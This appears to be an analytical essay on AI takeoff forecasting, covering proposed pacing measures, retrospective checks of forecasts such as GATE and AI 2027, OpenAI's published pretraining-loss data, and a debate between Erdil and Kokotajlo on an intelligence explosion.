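The AI Futures Project added training runs to its model in August to address policy questions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long initial stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. He also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days. The next day, Lifland (2026) published the model's estimates for these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Larsen and Dean (2026) had already estimated the effect of capping the share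 of compute that companies use for capabilities research in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
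| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | about 1 year |

A six-week delay to a training run sets the company back two or three days because research continues in the meantime. The company keeps its staff, its experiments and its existing models, and it can use what it learns in the delayed run. A 14-day wait for each new model causes a larger setback because the lost time accumulates over several generations.

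Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. He describes the estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait as medians of wide distributions, with generous assumptions about how strictly companies would apply the rule. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days, because it depends mainly on whether research can continue with older models.

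In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They give the same explanation, that the best model already in use is only slightly behind the one a company is holding back. Superintelligence is a later milestone than either of Lifland's, so the lost time would have longer to build up. But they used the same model, so their agreement with Lifland confirms the calculation but doesn't test the assumptions behind it.

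## Checking the forecasts against 2025 and 2026

A fair test of a forecasting model compares a forecast made before the events with both what happened and what a simple trend line would have predicted. AI has improved steadily for years, so any model that predicts improvement will look partly right. A causal model justifies its extra parameters only if it predicts better than the trend line.

Takeoff models have had few such tests, because most of their output describes what happens after AI automates research, which hasn't happened yet. Modellers also revise their forecasts often. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in April, August and November 2026, so each version could be checked against at most about four months of new data.

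The rule for drawing the trend line also needs to be fixed in advance. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index was 144.6 at the end of March 2025, 147.1 in mid-April and 150.0 in August. A straight line through the March and August scores gives 158.7 for early March 2026, while one through the April and August scores gives 155.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released that month, scored 158.6, almost exactly on the first line and about two and a half months of progress above the second. Anyone choosing between the lines afterwards could therefore make a rival forecasting model look good or bad.

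Epoch AI avoided this problem when it studied whether progress had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It judged each candidate curve by how well it predicted data left out of the fit. Two straight lines with a break between them did best on three of four measures, and a single line did best on the fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. None of the takeoff models has a comparable score.

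Forecasts made without such models have also been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra recorded predictions for the whole year, and a month later she wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her predictions about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

### GATE's $25 trillion

GATE has the most specific forecast about money. Its default figure for AI investment in 2025, $25 trillion, was about 125 times actual spending on compute. Even if that spending doubled every year, it would not reach $25 trillion until about 2032.

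GATE's other main forecast is that the world economy will grow 23 percent in 2027, which has not started yet. World output has been growing about 3 percent a year. Extrapolating past growth and spending would have been much more accurate than GATE on investment, and will almost certainly be more accurate on growth.

To test the rest of GATE, someone would have to enter actual spending, as Benzell proposed, and measure the share of all tasks that AI can do. Nobody has a good way to measure that share.

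### The AI 2027 scenario after twenty months

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story with dated events, which makes it easier to check than most models. In the story, companies in mid-2025 sell AI agents as personal assistants that can order food or add up expenses, but few people use them because they are unreliable. Specialized agents for coding and research begin to change those professions, and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. By late 2025, a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, is building the largest data centres in the world, and its competitors are three to nine months behind.

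These early entries are mostly descriptions, and a reader could score many of them as either right or wrong. The numbers are more useful. In the scenario, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-1, uses 4 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute, 200 times as much as GPT-4.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events had moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. That put them two to five months behind the scenario, counting from its publication in April 2025. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive between May and December 2027 instead of in March 2027, and superintelligence between March 2028 and January 2029 instead of in December 2027.

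In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. This is very different from their estimate three months earlier, but both can be right. The August figure describes the general pace of events, while the November one covers only how much AI speeds up AI research. The rest of the scenario depends on the speed of research.

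If METR's estimate holds up, the story was more accurate on this quantity than a plain trend line, which includes no speed-up from AI. It was also more accurate than the August version of the AI Futures Model, which had far more equations and sixteen more months of data but gave the speed-up less than a 4 percent chance even with its most aggressive settings. This is a single comparison that depends on one study of one company, and the forecasters evaluated their own forecasts.

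One of them had done well before without a fitted model. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year scenario that predicted models reasoning in steps, wide-ranging export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Good judgment may explain both successes better than any equation does.

The scenario's writers considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Scoring the story as a forecast therefore means testing a path they thought was probably too fast.

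### What OpenAI published

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released pretraining loss data, which companies rarely share. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this loss log-perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argues that developers should adopt it as a shared measure for safety standards, even though publishing it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

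The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent respectively.

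*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Standard scaling laws, the regular curves that relate loss to training compute, suggest the opposite. They have the form

loss = floor + k · (effective compute)^(−a)

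where k and a are positive constants and the floor is the part of the text that no model could predict. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes a tenth of the loss above the floor. If that part starts at 0.50, the first tenfold increase lowers it by 0.050, the second by 0.045 and the third by 0.041. With steady growth in compute and algorithms, loss should fall more and more slowly.

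Under the formula, loss can fall seven times as fast after the break only if effective compute goes through more than seven times as many tenfold increases a year. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining was growing tenfold a year before 2026, it would have to have grown more than ten-million-fold a year since. That is not believable, so either growth before the break was unusually slow or the measurements exaggerate the break.

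There is good evidence for unusually slow growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had almost the same loss as GPT-4 nearly three years earlier, so nearly all of the decline in loss before 2026 had happened by the time of GPT-4. The similar losses also suggest that OpenAI, at least, was not yet pretraining anything like Agent-1.

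Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its sample of test text is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the score. Mowshowitz doubts that such problems explain the break. The sample is also all code, so training on more code would lower the loss without improving the model as much in other areas.

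### Loss and capability

Even an accurate loss curve describes only part of AI progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and notes the same gap. Kaplan finds loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but lists drawbacks to using it as a limit on development.

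OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in 2026, but the capability indices did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that models may differ in how well they use a longer output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a model taking a test can write pages of reasoning first, so a developer can improve one score without improving the other.

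This is awkward for takeoff models, because most of them contain a single quantity A that reduces the resources needed for everything at once. Using the loss record as input would give a huge acceleration in early 2026, while using the capabilities index would give a much smaller one or none. The models also don't forecast which abilities arrive at which loss, something Yudkowsky said "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted.

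### A backlog or a feedback loop

OpenAI's record doesn't yet show self-sustaining acceleration, because the company's outside inputs grew too. Its supply of chips was expanding, and it greatly increased the share of its research compute that runs AI coders. We can't use the loss curve to separate the effect of giving AI coders more chips, which is an outside input, from the feedback loop, in which better AI gets more research done on the same chips.

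The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no feedback. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph, it finished a base model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI then had spare chips and could train larger models in quick succession. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, and outside estimates suggest the largest training runs take three or four months, so the dates fit. gw argues that METR should have included this as the baseline explanation, without insisting that it is true.

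A backlog is a strong candidate explanation, since it accounts for both the slow years and the sudden drop. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in roughly four years, or about 0.06 a year. Clearing a backlog would have compressed much of that decline into a few months. The explanation also predicts that the sudden drop won't repeat, because a company can clear a backlog only once. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. How long it takes to get there from 0.76 depends on which pace continues.

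| Yearly fall in loss | Period it comes from | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | Since February 2026 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 0.06 | Average since GPT-3.5 | 12 months | 16 months |
| 0.022 | 2022 to early 2026 | 33 months | 44 months |

If the loop is taking over, OpenAI should get there at least as fast as the pace in the first row, but if OpenAI was clearing a backlog, its pace should drop towards the one in the second. More chips could also keep the pace up, so the result would be weak evidence unless OpenAI also published each model's training compute.

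Experiments could separate the causes more directly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the publicly known training recipe and the public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. A laboratory could run the same experiment with its own recipes and data from before and after February 2026. The result would matter for takeoff models because they treat all software progress as the product of research effort, while some gains in data may come from collecting more of it.

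The size of the test runs would also matter. Some algorithms help mainly in large runs, so progress that came from chips can look like progress in software. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that this distortion is small if companies measure their progress every few months, because compute grows little between measurements. He guesses that they do, and asks them to publish the data that would show it.

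Anthropic's acceleration has a similar rival explanation. A late 2026 entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) breaks the capabilities index down by company. The industry's pace doubled in 2024 only because OpenAI's did. Anthropic's pace doubled once, in late 2025, and was roughly constant before and after. Few people credited AI coders with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of the time were too weak. The usual explanation was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. nostalgebraist suggests that the same technique, reaching Anthropic a year later, could explain the second acceleration.

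METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but Anthropic redacted the evidence, so outsiders can't properly compare that explanation with the alternative, a one-time technique. The future slope of the trend line should help distinguish them, because a one-time technique would raise the slope once, while a feedback loop would keep raising it.

Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but denies that AI labour caused it must conclude that each unit of effort now produces more progress than before, which also strengthens the loop. This argument is weaker if the gain came from reinforcement learning. A new technique can make progress easier for a couple of years without making later research any easier, and the returns to research depend on later ideas too.

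### Erdil, Kokotajlo and one assumption

Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project and now works at Google DeepMind, discussed this evidence with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at over 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and the rest of the AI Futures Project had also moved to 2027. Paul Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018, now gives a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

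The dates aren't quite comparable, since full automation covers far more work than AI research does. But the gap between 2027 and 2040 is much larger than the gap between the probabilities, which Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed was not huge. If an intelligence explosion brings full automation with it, changing its probability can move the median by more than a decade. Erdil's 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029 and median of 2040 would leave 30 percentage points for all other routes combined between those dates. Someone who agreed with Erdil about those routes but raised the 20 percent to 50 would have a median of 2029 or earlier.

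Erdil said he differs from both Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly in how much he believes in a software-only singularity, meaning a software intelligence explosion that runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out. He thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in one. Kokotajlo expects a large acceleration once AI does the research, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for so much training data to disappear as progress speeds up.

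In terms of the standard equation, Davidson and Houlden disagree with Erdil about whether r stays above 1 when compute is held fixed, and for how many doublings of software. They probably agree on the growth rates already measured, since Erdil helped produce the 2024 estimates of r, most of them above 1, that Davidson and Houlden used as their starting point. The remaining disagreement is about how to adjust those estimates from human researchers with a growing supply of chips to AI researchers with a fixed supply. Much of that adjustment depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, and data from AI companies give values on both sides of the threshold.

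METR's finding narrows the dispute only a little, because scarce compute could still slow research later. Davidson is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project, but he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion.

For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives by then, Erdil's doubts about the loop will have been wrong. If it doesn't, the result will be harder to interpret, because Kokotajlo allows that AI research might not be fully automated until 2028 or 2029, and the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down.
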